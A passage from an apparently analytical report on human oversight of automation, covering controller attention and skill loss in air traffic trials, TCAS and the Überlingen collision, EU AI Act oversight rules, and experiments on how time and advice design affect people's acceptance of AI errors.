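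Mallard's design closely fits this description. It would handle routine conflicts on fixed routes, call for help when its search failed, and leave the traffic to people when storms made the routes unusable.

The Delft trials give some evidence about the loss of attention. In the first trial, all six controllers said they paid less attention to the automated flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One didn't notice a conflict between an automated flight and one of his own until the two-minute alert. He said the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (the software's flights were shown in blue). With the invented times above, he would have had 30 seconds to choose a solution. This was only one incident, but he was a professional, and it happened within 90 minutes of his starting to share the work with the software.

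De Rooij's experiment with frozen pictures comes closer to measuring how long controllers need to take over. After the ten controllers had dealt with the flights on the screen, one or two automated flights appeared, as if the controllers had not noticed them before. The controllers took a median of 1.7 seconds to judge the new situation with one new flight and 3.4 seconds with two.

A controller can spare a few seconds even after a two-minute alert. But if the time kept growing at 1.7 seconds per flight, a controller who suddenly received 15 unfamiliar flights would need about 26 seconds just to look for conflicts, almost the whole 30-second window. The search could take even longer, since the number of pairs of flights grows faster than the number of flights. De Rooij didn't test a takeover on that scale.

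Loss of skill is harder to study because it takes months, far longer than the malfunction test in TAPAS. De Rooij cites reports that controllers noticed their skills declining when traffic was very low during the COVID-19 pandemic, and spent more time in simulators to stay ready for heavy traffic. This supports Bainbridge's point about practice, although the cause was low traffic rather than automation.

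### Keeping people able to take over

Regular manual work is the most direct remedy. Procter and Rouncefield report that British controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector. They suggest that controllers who would otherwise only supervise software keep doing hands-on work and rotate between roles.

Fourteen hours of manual control a month may preserve routine skills but provide little experience of rare problems. Suppose one kind of difficult conflict occurs once every 500 hours of controlling. A controller who works 100 hours a month by hand meets it about every five months, while one who works 14 hours meets it about every three years.

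Simulator training can fill that gap by presenting the difficult conflict several times in one afternoon. It can also include software failures that controllers might otherwise never see. But people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the training prepares them better for solving a problem than for noticing one on a quiet night. Unannounced failures during long, otherwise ordinary sessions would better test whether they notice, but would take far more of controllers' time.

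Partial delegation keeps controllers practising throughout the shift, including on the more difficult flights. It also avoids splitting the work on every flight between software and the controller. De Rooij and colleagues cite research in which controllers understood the traffic less well and chose less efficient solutions when software detected the conflicts and left people to solve them.

But even well-practised controllers may not be able to take over every flight. De Rooij's final simulation had up to 35 flights in the airspace at once, while Maastricht lets a controller handle at most 24 at peak times when all the sectors in that airspace are combined. De Rooij set the number higher partly because the participants didn't have to use the radio and the software handled half the flights. If the software had stopped, one controller would have had up to 35 flights, 11 more than the real limit.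 The study excluded such failures.

A centre could avoid this by admitting only as many flights as its controllers can handle without the software. The automation would then make their work easier but wouldn't let the same staff handle more traffic, one of the main reasons for wanting it. Mallard's test for lost radio contact suggests a less restrictive precaution. If aircraft can stay apart for 15 minutes without new instructions, a controller who takes over has time to understand the traffic and call a colleague. The centre would still have to keep other flights from entering during those minutes, including some already in the air.

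## Collision avoidance in the last seconds: TCAS and the Überlingen accident

If a controller fails to keep two airliners apart, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on board each aircraft tells the pilots to climb or descend, often with about half a minute left. TCAS chooses the manoeuvre without anyone on the ground checking it. Pilots normally have to follow its instruction even if the controller has just told them to do the opposite.

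Aviation authorities require TCAS on all but the smallest airliners, even though nobody has time to review its instructions. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing 71 people, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Authorities then made it much clearer that TCAS takes priority over controllers.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

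TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that also answer air traffic control's radar. From the replies, it works out each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. The FAA's introduction to TCAS explains that the alerts depend mainly on time rather than distance. The system estimates the number of seconds to the closest approach, $\tau$, from the distance in nautical miles and the closing speed in knots:

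$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}} \times 3600$$

TCAS does a similar calculation for altitude and alerts the crew only if both results are below a threshold. It also uses fixed minimum distances, because the time alone would not trigger a warning when aircraft converge very slowly. The thresholds are larger at high altitude.

| Altitude | Warning | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
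| 2,350 to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

The warning is a voice saying "traffic, traffic". The crew look for the other aircraft but don't manoeuvre yet. The order, officially called a "resolution advisory", is a short phrase such as "climb, climb".

TCAS chooses between ordering a climb and a descent by simulating both and comparing the vertical distance each would give at the closest approach. It aims for 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude, according to FAA slides from 2024. If both directions would achieve this, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

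When both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to select a direction sends its selection to the other by data link, and the other selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

### Why a controller can't review the order

TCAS assumes that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. At cruising altitude it aims for 600 feet of vertical distance, which takes one aircraft 24 seconds at that rate, plus about 2 seconds to reach the rate. The lead time is therefore 31 seconds, and the order comes 35 seconds before the closest approach:

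$$\text{review window} = 35 - (5 + 2 + 24) = 4 \text{ seconds}$$

If both aircraft obey, they move apart twice as fast and the window grows to 16 seconds. But most controllers learn of a TCAS order only when the crew report it by radio. At Überlingen, the controller's first instruction to descend took almost eight seconds to say. A report and a reply of that length would use up the 16 seconds before the controller had looked at the radar, and the radar picture in Zurich updated only every 12 seconds.

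### The last minute over Überlingen

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the collision from flight recorders, radar and data stored in one TCAS unit (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and 9 crew, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on crossing paths, in German airspace that the Zurich control centre managed. Times are in UTC.

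| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out that TCAS says climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
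| 21:35:02 | Pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:05 | Pilot pushes forward again | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report the TCAS descent; the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

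TCAS estimated the time to collision accurately. In the 24 seconds before it issued its orders, the distance between the aircraft fell from 11.97 to 7.11 nautical miles, a closing speed of 729 knots. At that speed they were 35 seconds from meeting, and they collided 36 seconds later.

The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the approaching aircraft for well over a minute, so it didn't take them by surprise. They had to choose between two contradictory instructions, and the controller repeated his while they were still hesitating. Flight International reports that he also told them the other aircraft was at their 2 o'clock, to the right, when it was at about 10 o'clock, to the left.

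The two instructions together sent both aircraft down, but either one alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the impact, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed level. A Boeing descending at 1,500 feet a minute would have passed roughly 700 feet below a Tupolev that stayed level.

### The safeguards lost before the flights met

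Some of the reasons for the controller's late instruction dated back at least six days. The Swiss air navigation company had planned to change its division of the upper airspace on the night of the accident, and technicians had to take several systems out of normal operation. A memorandum of 25 June listed the systems and stated that controllers would work in a reduced "fallback" mode. It didn't spell out that controllers would lose their visual conflict warning or mention that technicians would switch off the direct telephone lines to other centres.

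The visual warning normally appears 120 seconds before two aircraft come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. These two came that close at about 21:34:59, so the warning would have appeared at about 21:33, almost two minutes before the controller first told the Tupolev to descend. A separate sound alarm still worked, but it was designed to go off only once aircraft were within that distance. It went off at 21:35:00, and nobody in the room heard it.

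Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. In theory they could have alerted the aircraft on the international emergency frequency, but regulations required them to coordinate with the Zurich controller first. Because they couldn't reach him, they didn't warn the aircraft.

The Zurich controller was also alone. The night shift had two controllers, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15, under an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. The other had to do both jobs and some of the supervisor's. He was using two workstations and two radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen. He tried seven times to telephone that airport, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

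Six days' notice gave planners plenty of time to consider how these losses would combine, but to do so someone had to compare the technical plan with what staff actually did at night. The roster alone would have suggested that two controllers were working, and the memorandum did not mention the telephones.

### Why TCAS has priority over the controller

Before the accident, the rules didn't make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. The BFU quotes one text from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, that warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order, and another that left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's flight manual treated obeying controllers and keeping watch outside as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Regulators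 and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's rules differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

Giving TCAS and the controller equal authority is dangerous because, when their instructions conflict, one crew may follow TCAS and the other the controller. TCAS selected a descent for the Boeing on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. The controller couldn't coordinate the two aircraft in this way, because he was speaking to only one of the crews and didn't know what TCAS had ordered. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS ordered it. The controller didn't hear the report, and he had already repeated his instruction by then.

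Only the pilots receive both instructions, so the rule about which one to follow has to bind them. EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), a safety letter published four months after the accident, tells pilots to follow the TCAS order and notify the controller as soon as possible. The FAA also gives the TCAS order priority. Once a crew report a TCAS order, the controller must not contradict it, and is no longer responsible for that aircraft's normal separation until the manoeuvre is over.

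Under the FAA's guidance, pilots may decline a TCAS order if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can clearly see the other aircraft and be sure of staying apart. But they must not manoeuvre opposite to the order. Warnings about the ground or dangerous wind take precedence over TCAS orders.

### Newer systems and how well pilots comply

A crew can still make a mistake when the rule is clear, so engineers also changed the software. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, the version in use at Überlingen could reverse an order, for example from descend to climb, but sometimes failed to do so when both aircraft moved in the same direction and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude.

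Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. In a simulation that the BFU cites, the corrected software reversed the orders, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new order. The improved logic became part of version 7.1, whose standard was approved in June 2008, almost six years after the collision. Some pilots had also misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and responded by climbing or descending faster. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off".

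On most aircraft a pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, but *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* notes that the autopilot can fly it on some Airbus aircraft. Using the autopilot moves TCAS towards supervision with override. It could remove much of the five-second delay, and each second saved adds 25 feet of vertical distance. It also makes a response in the wrong direction less likely.

ACAS X, a newer family of systems, selects its orders from tables that a computer has optimised in advance, whereas TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* records that ICAO adopted standards for two of these systems in March 2022, applicable from that November. By April 2025, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* listed them alongside TCAS version 7.1 as meeting the European requirement. Permission to use ACAS X doesn't show how many airlines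 have installed it.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that pilots still often didn't fly TCAS orders correctly. Every day, some aircraft also flew with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that gives warnings but no orders. In 2011, the FAA was more optimistic, writing that wrong-direction responses were now rarely reported. The two findings are compatible, because a pilot can also fly an order incorrectly by responding late or climbing too slowly. Radar is also better evidence than voluntary reports for mistakes that pilots may not notice.

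### What justifies automatic authority

TCAS has a much narrower task than a controller. It gives only vertical instructions, in a few standard phrases, and doesn't have to find an efficient route or plan the rest of the sector's traffic. This makes it practical to test the system extensively before anyone relies on it.

The FAA reports that the developers of TCAS ran millions of computer simulations. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype on passenger flights for about 900 hours with the display hidden from the pilots, so engineers could study its orders without the risk that a crew would follow a bad one. In a second trial in 1987, which lasted about 1,200 hours, pilots could see the display and act on it. TCAS entered regular service in the United States in 1990, nine years after the FAA decided to develop it.

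The alternatives to an automatic order are also poor. By the time TCAS gives an order, the ordinary system for keeping aircraft apart has usually failed or is about to. TCAS needs no radar or telephone on the ground, so the maintenance in Zurich couldn't disable it.

The two TCAS units communicate to coordinate their actions, which the protective relays in the Iberian blackout did not do. The coordination protects the aircraft only if both crews follow the instructions.

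### The cost of unnecessary orders

Safety studies cited by the FAA found that TCAS would reduce the number of near-collisions by more than 90%, but would also cause a few. For example, if an aircraft reports the wrong altitude, TCAS may order a manoeuvre that brings the two aircraft closer together. It also can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

Unnecessary orders are a more routine problem. Suppose one aircraft is level at 36,000 feet and another is climbing towards 35,000 feet at 3,000 feet a minute. At 34,250 feet, the second aircraft is 1,750 feet below the first and would reach its altitude in 35 seconds if it kept climbing at that rate. If their paths also cross, TCAS may give an order, although the second aircraft was going to level off 1,000 feet below the first. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would level off before it came within 35 seconds of the first aircraft's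 altitude. The FAA therefore encourages pilots to slow their climb or descent near the assigned altitude, and the software can delay an order by up to 5 seconds in case the other aircraft levels off.

A pilot who follows an unnecessary order typically deviates by 300 to 500 feet, which disrupts the controller's plan. Overreacting can injure passengers or bring the aircraft too close to a third one. Too many unnecessary orders would also weaken pilots' trust. The FAA and airlines rejected earlier collision avoidance systems partly because they expected frequent false alarms in busy airspace.

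A pilot usually can't tell within five seconds whether a TCAS order is necessary. Following every order would make sense even if only one in 1,000 prevented a collision, as long as the other 999 caused only small deviations and TCAS rarely created new dangers.

Designers could give people more time by making TCAS act earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary orders. With a threshold of 60 seconds, the aircraft at Überlingen would have received their orders when they were 12 nautical miles apart. At that distance, controllers still resolve many conflicts themselves, so TCAS would often interrupt them needlessly.

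## Whether reviewers use the time they are given

A pilot has only a few seconds to respond to a TCAS order and must obey it, whereas a day-ahead planner has hours. The case for automating the planner's decisions depends on people using those hours to check them. European law makes a similar assumption about anyone who oversees high-risk AI. Experiments only partly support this assumption. People reject more bad advice when they have longer to think, but they still accept a lot of it, and seeing the advice first can harm their decisions more than extra time helps.

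### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard a system's output or stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Under the Act, though, overseers should have the competence, training and authority for the job and, where relevant, systems should have built-in limits that the systems can't override.

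In electricity, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running the supply, meaning a component whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. Software that disconnects lines to stop a cascade would probably count. A planning aid such as GridOptions is a less clear case, since operators can decline its plans. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, including electricity, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover.

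Road traffic is on the list, but air traffic and railways aren't. The Act leaves AI in aviation and rail equipment mainly to those industries' safety laws, and requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed rules under those laws. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI into three levels by how much authority people keep. At level 1, the AI assists a person, who has full authority. At level 2, it works in a team with a person and may share that authority. At level 3, it decides and acts largely by itself, and the person has little or no authority.

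Neither Article 14 nor EASA's levels set different requirements for planning and for real-time use. Under Article 14, oversight should suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. That leaves room to consider how long people have to decide, but the article sets no minimum time, so the same wording covers an operator with a minute and a planner with a day.

Compliance is also hard to test. A company can show that the stop button works and that staff have taken a course on automation bias, but neither proves that reviewers will reject a bad proposal. To find that out, someone has to show them proposals that contain mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

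### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps people reject wrong advice from an AI. They suspected that people anchor on the AI's answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. Adjusting takes effort, so someone in a hurry may stop early.

The researchers recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice questions, the participants answered 36 more, each with a prediction from an AI. Depending on the block, they had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question and couldn't move on early. On eight questions, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

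Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the fitted trend, the rejection rate rose by about 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the true gain over 15 seconds could be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 27.

Extra time seems to have helped only where participants had reason to know better than the AI. On the other 28 questions, they disagreed with it about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit, although it was wrong on seven of them. Even if every disagreement was on one of those seven, they accepted at least about 60% of the AI's mistakes. The researchers had also given them a reason to trust it too much by telling them it was 85% accurate, when only 58% of its predictions in the test were right.

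In a second experiment, with 479 people, the researchers tried giving participants more time on questions where the AI had low confidence. They hid three of the ten facts from the AI, so participants had information it lacked. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI had low confidence and was wrong.

| Group | Time for these questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 s | 61.8% |
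| Same time for every question | 17.5 s | 36.4% |
| Time assigned at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 s | 37.5% |
| More time, plus a label showing the AI's confidence | 25 s | 43.8% |

More time alone made almost no difference, but the AI's advice made people much less accurate. With the same 25 seconds and the same facts, they were right 62% of the time without the AI and less than 38% of the time with it. The confidence label helped somewhat, but every group that received it also had extra time, so the two effects can't be separated.

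Across all the questions, every group scored between 61% and 62%. A simplified calculation shows why catching more errors may barely change the total. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are right, $a_r$ the share of right proposals that the reviewer accepts, and $a_w$ the share of wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong proposal counts as a correct decision, then

$$\text{correct decisions} = p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

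Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and extra review cuts the acceptance of wrong proposals from 52% to 33%, as in the first experiment. The share of correct decisions rises by $0.05 \times 19 = 0.95$ percentage points. If the reviewer also grows more suspicious and rejects one more good proposal in every 100, the share falls by $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$ points, which cancels the gain. The extra review is still worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection, which may be true when the error blacks out a region.

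### Working against the clock

Time pressure had a clearer effect in a study by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens using a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

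In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no clock or with one that recommended 60 seconds per question. The clock turned red when the time ran out but didn't cut anyone off. "Bad advice followed" is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people adopted. It includes some acceptable answers, because a second-best medicine earned half a point.

| | Average score: no clock / clock | Seconds per question: no clock / clock | Bad advice followed: no clock / clock |
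|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

People who saw the AI's advice from the start followed much more bad advice when they were under time pressure. Yet their scores hardly fell, while the scores of people without AI dropped by 15 points. Hurried people checked the advice less but still did better with it than without it. This favours giving AI advice to operators who are short of time, if the advice is usually good and occasionally accepting a mistake is tolerable.

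In another of the study's experiments, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clock. The clock didn't significantly increase their reliance on bad advice, apparently because people who had worked with it stayed fast after it was removed. Five-minute shifts are weak evidence about habits that form over years, but if the effect carries over to real jobs, a planner who learned to review on the busiest days of summer may keep the same pace in November and leave the spare time unused.

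People who followed the most bad advice in the first ten minutes also tended to follow the most in the next ten. On hard questions under time pressure, the more trusting half of participants scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered before seeing it. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a control centre could learn more from testing its own reviewers than from an average across other people.

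### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways to make people think before they rely on an AI. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

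When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three other designs combined, a fairly small effect (0.36 standard deviations). The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with those other designs, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Making people think first therefore undid less than half of the harm from bad advice.

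Making participants think first also brought no overall gain. Counting both choices on every question, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 35% when they saw the suggestion immediately. They rated the designs that made them think as more complex, and those who benefited were mostly people who enjoy demanding mental work. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a 30-second wait works as well as writing down an answer.

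### Where the results conflict

Swaroop and colleagues summarise experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Anchoring could explain why time pressure sometimes increases reliance and sometimes reduces it, if a hurried person keeps whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's.

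More time doesn't always lead to better decisions either. In a clinical annotation study by Levy and colleagues, also in that summary, people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but still did worse on them than on the others. They may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it.

The participants in the three main experiments were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Flow managers might catch more mistakes because they know their airspace, or fewer because they have approved so many good plans. De Rooij's trials used working air traffic controllers, but varied which flights they handled, not how much time they had. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues as a sign that using AI can erode expertise in safety-critical work. That study is relevant to whether experts will still be able to spot a mistake,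 but it provides little evidence about how they would use an extra hour.

The tasks were also very short, usually about a minute or less. If the trend in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment continued, people would reject every reversed prediction after 58 seconds. The trend must flatten at some point, so we can't use it to predict what a planner would do with several free hours.

### Why spare time goes unused, and what might help

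Even a long interval leaves little time for each proposal when there are many, as it did for the two reviewers who had 60 proposals and 8 minutes for each. Rastogi and colleagues show mathematically that, if extra time helps only on proposals the AI is unsure of, reviewers should give the minimum time to the confident ones and the rest to the unsure ones. Their second experiment supports this only weakly. Participants who got more time for unsure predictions, without being told why, even began to reject more of the confident ones, perhaps because the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was.

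Sorting also does little about the AI's confident mistakes. People working without the AI were right on only 30% of the questions that it got confidently wrong, so those questions were hard for people too. A centre could instead limit the workload. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) keeps a rule that total workload shouldn't increase without proof that people and automation together can handle it safely.

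Showing advice only for selected cases would save reading time, but it can lead people to follow more bad advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, this happened when participants without time pressure received immediate advice on only some questions rather than all of them. The difference disappeared under time pressure, so the problem may be greater in a planning office, where people aren't rushed, than in a control room.

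Errors in a mature system are also rare, which makes checking feel pointless. In the experiments, between a quarter and two-fifths of the advice was bad. But if one proposal in 1,000 is bad and a planner reviews 30 a day, the planner will see a bad one about every 33 working days. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring.

When real errors are rare, an office can measure reviewers' attention by planting errors, as the researchers did with their reversed predictions, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Two planted errors a week give about 100 results a year. If reviewers catch 70 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. The FAA can learn far less from the number of flights that its three-office review chain approved. None of the three experiments tested whether planted errors make reviewers more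 attentive. Planting too many could also make reviewers stop trusting the AI, which is why Rastogi and colleagues limited theirs.

Day-ahead offices have an advantage here because staff can withdraw a false proposal hours before it would take effect. Nobody could safely do the same with live aircraft two minutes apart, so controllers need simulators. IFATCA proposes that their training cover automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year.

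Reviewers may also have no independent information to check a proposal against. If the planner and the software use the same wind forecast, an extra hour of review won't reveal an error in the forecast. IFATCA's policy is that controllers shouldn't be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data if they had no way to check it.

A separate forecast or a call to someone at the site would help, but only if reviewers still give it weight after seeing the machine's answer. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment had three facts that the AI lacked, but used them much less once they had seen its prediction. Recording a judgement before the advice appears helps reviewers keep using what they know, and took Swaroop and colleagues' timed participants only 14 seconds longer per question.

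Flow managers can't work out a national delay plan by hand before looking at the software's plan. But they could first write down which five sectors they expect to be busiest and roughly how much delay seems reasonable, then examine any large differences between their estimates and the plan. This partial version seems sensible, though the evidence for it comes from puzzles that people could solve by themselves.

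Refusing a proposal often takes more work than accepting it. Suppose a planner can approve a proposal with one click but needs 15 minutes of telephone calls to refuse it. If the planner refuses every proposal that seems to have a 5% chance of being bad, stopping each bad one takes an average of five hours of calls. That time may be well spent for the public but still make the planner's monthly figures look poor. Gaube and colleagues include productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance in their list of things that undermine oversight.

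Managers can make refusal as easy as approval, give reviewers the authority to delay a plan, and stop counting approvals as output. The experiments offer no direct evidence for these measures, because participants could reject advice without penalty and earned a small bonus for being right. The results may therefore overstate how well review works in workplaces where a refusal annoys other departments.

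Finally, some plans, like those in TAPAS, are too interdependent to change piece by piece. Reviewers have little reason to study a plan they can't change, and the flow managers in TAPAS expected to read few of the detailed explanations.

Software that offers several complete plans, as GridOptions does, gives reviewers a real choice without making them repair a plan by hand. The software could also rework the plan after each objection, as the TAPAS participants requested. Both methods take time, which a day-ahead office has, but we still lack evidence on how many errors they catch.

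### Reviewing a decision and reviewing the pattern

People can also oversee software by reviewing its past decisions, hundreds at a time. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers and work through an example from air traffic control.

| Layer | Who does it | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Continuously | Accept, change or override a recommendation; switch off a function |
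| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | After incidents, and weekly or monthly | Retrain or redesign the software; change how staff use it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents | Demand evidence or corrections; suspend a system |

In the real-time layer, controllers oversee the software as part of controlling traffic, each time they accept or override a suggested turn. They compare its predictions with the radar, the flight data and what they know of the local airspace, and can ask a pilot or supervisor if something looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues note that this can fail if the controller and supervisor each leave a problem to the other, or if the controller is too busy.

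The framework's layers of review do not correspond to the planning phases. A planner may have a day to approve tomorrow's sector plan, but the framework classes this as real-time oversight because the planner can stop an individual output before it causes harm. The systemic layer has no review window because it examines decisions that have already taken effect.

Suppose conflict-resolution software overestimates how fast heavy aircraft climb. A controller with 90 seconds to review a decision notices that one climb looks too slow and overrides it. Four colleagues do the same on other shifts. Each override prevents one problem but doesn't correct the software. At the end of the month, an engineer finds that controllers overrode 40 of 50 climbs for heavy aircraft but only 20 of 1,000 for the rest, and the developers correct the climb rate. More time to review any single flight would not have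 made the pattern as clear.

This kind of review suits fast decisions because it doesn't take up the controller's time while they are being made. It also suits systems that apply a fixed rule, such as CASA. But it can't catch a mistake before the first flight is affected, so it can replace approval before action only where other safeguards limit the harm from early mistakes. Gaube and colleagues note that air traffic organisations often run system changes in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using them, so some of those mistakes happen in simulation, where they hurt nobody.

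"Planning Ahead and Acting in Real Time" is less convincing in claiming that infeasible oversight is almost unheard of in air traffic control. At Überlingen, a lone controller had no chance to oversee the TCAS orders. The framework is also a way to assign and document responsibilities. Its developers applied it to four fields on paper and haven't measured whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

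Like the individual review, the monthly review can miss mistakes that controllers don't notice, because it relies on a log of overrides. If automation bias leads controllers to accept 45 of the 50 slow climbs, the log shows a 90% acceptance rate, and the engineer may conclude that the software handles heavy aircraft well. Engineers can avoid this by comparing every predicted climb, including those that controllers accepted, with the radar record of what the aircraft did.
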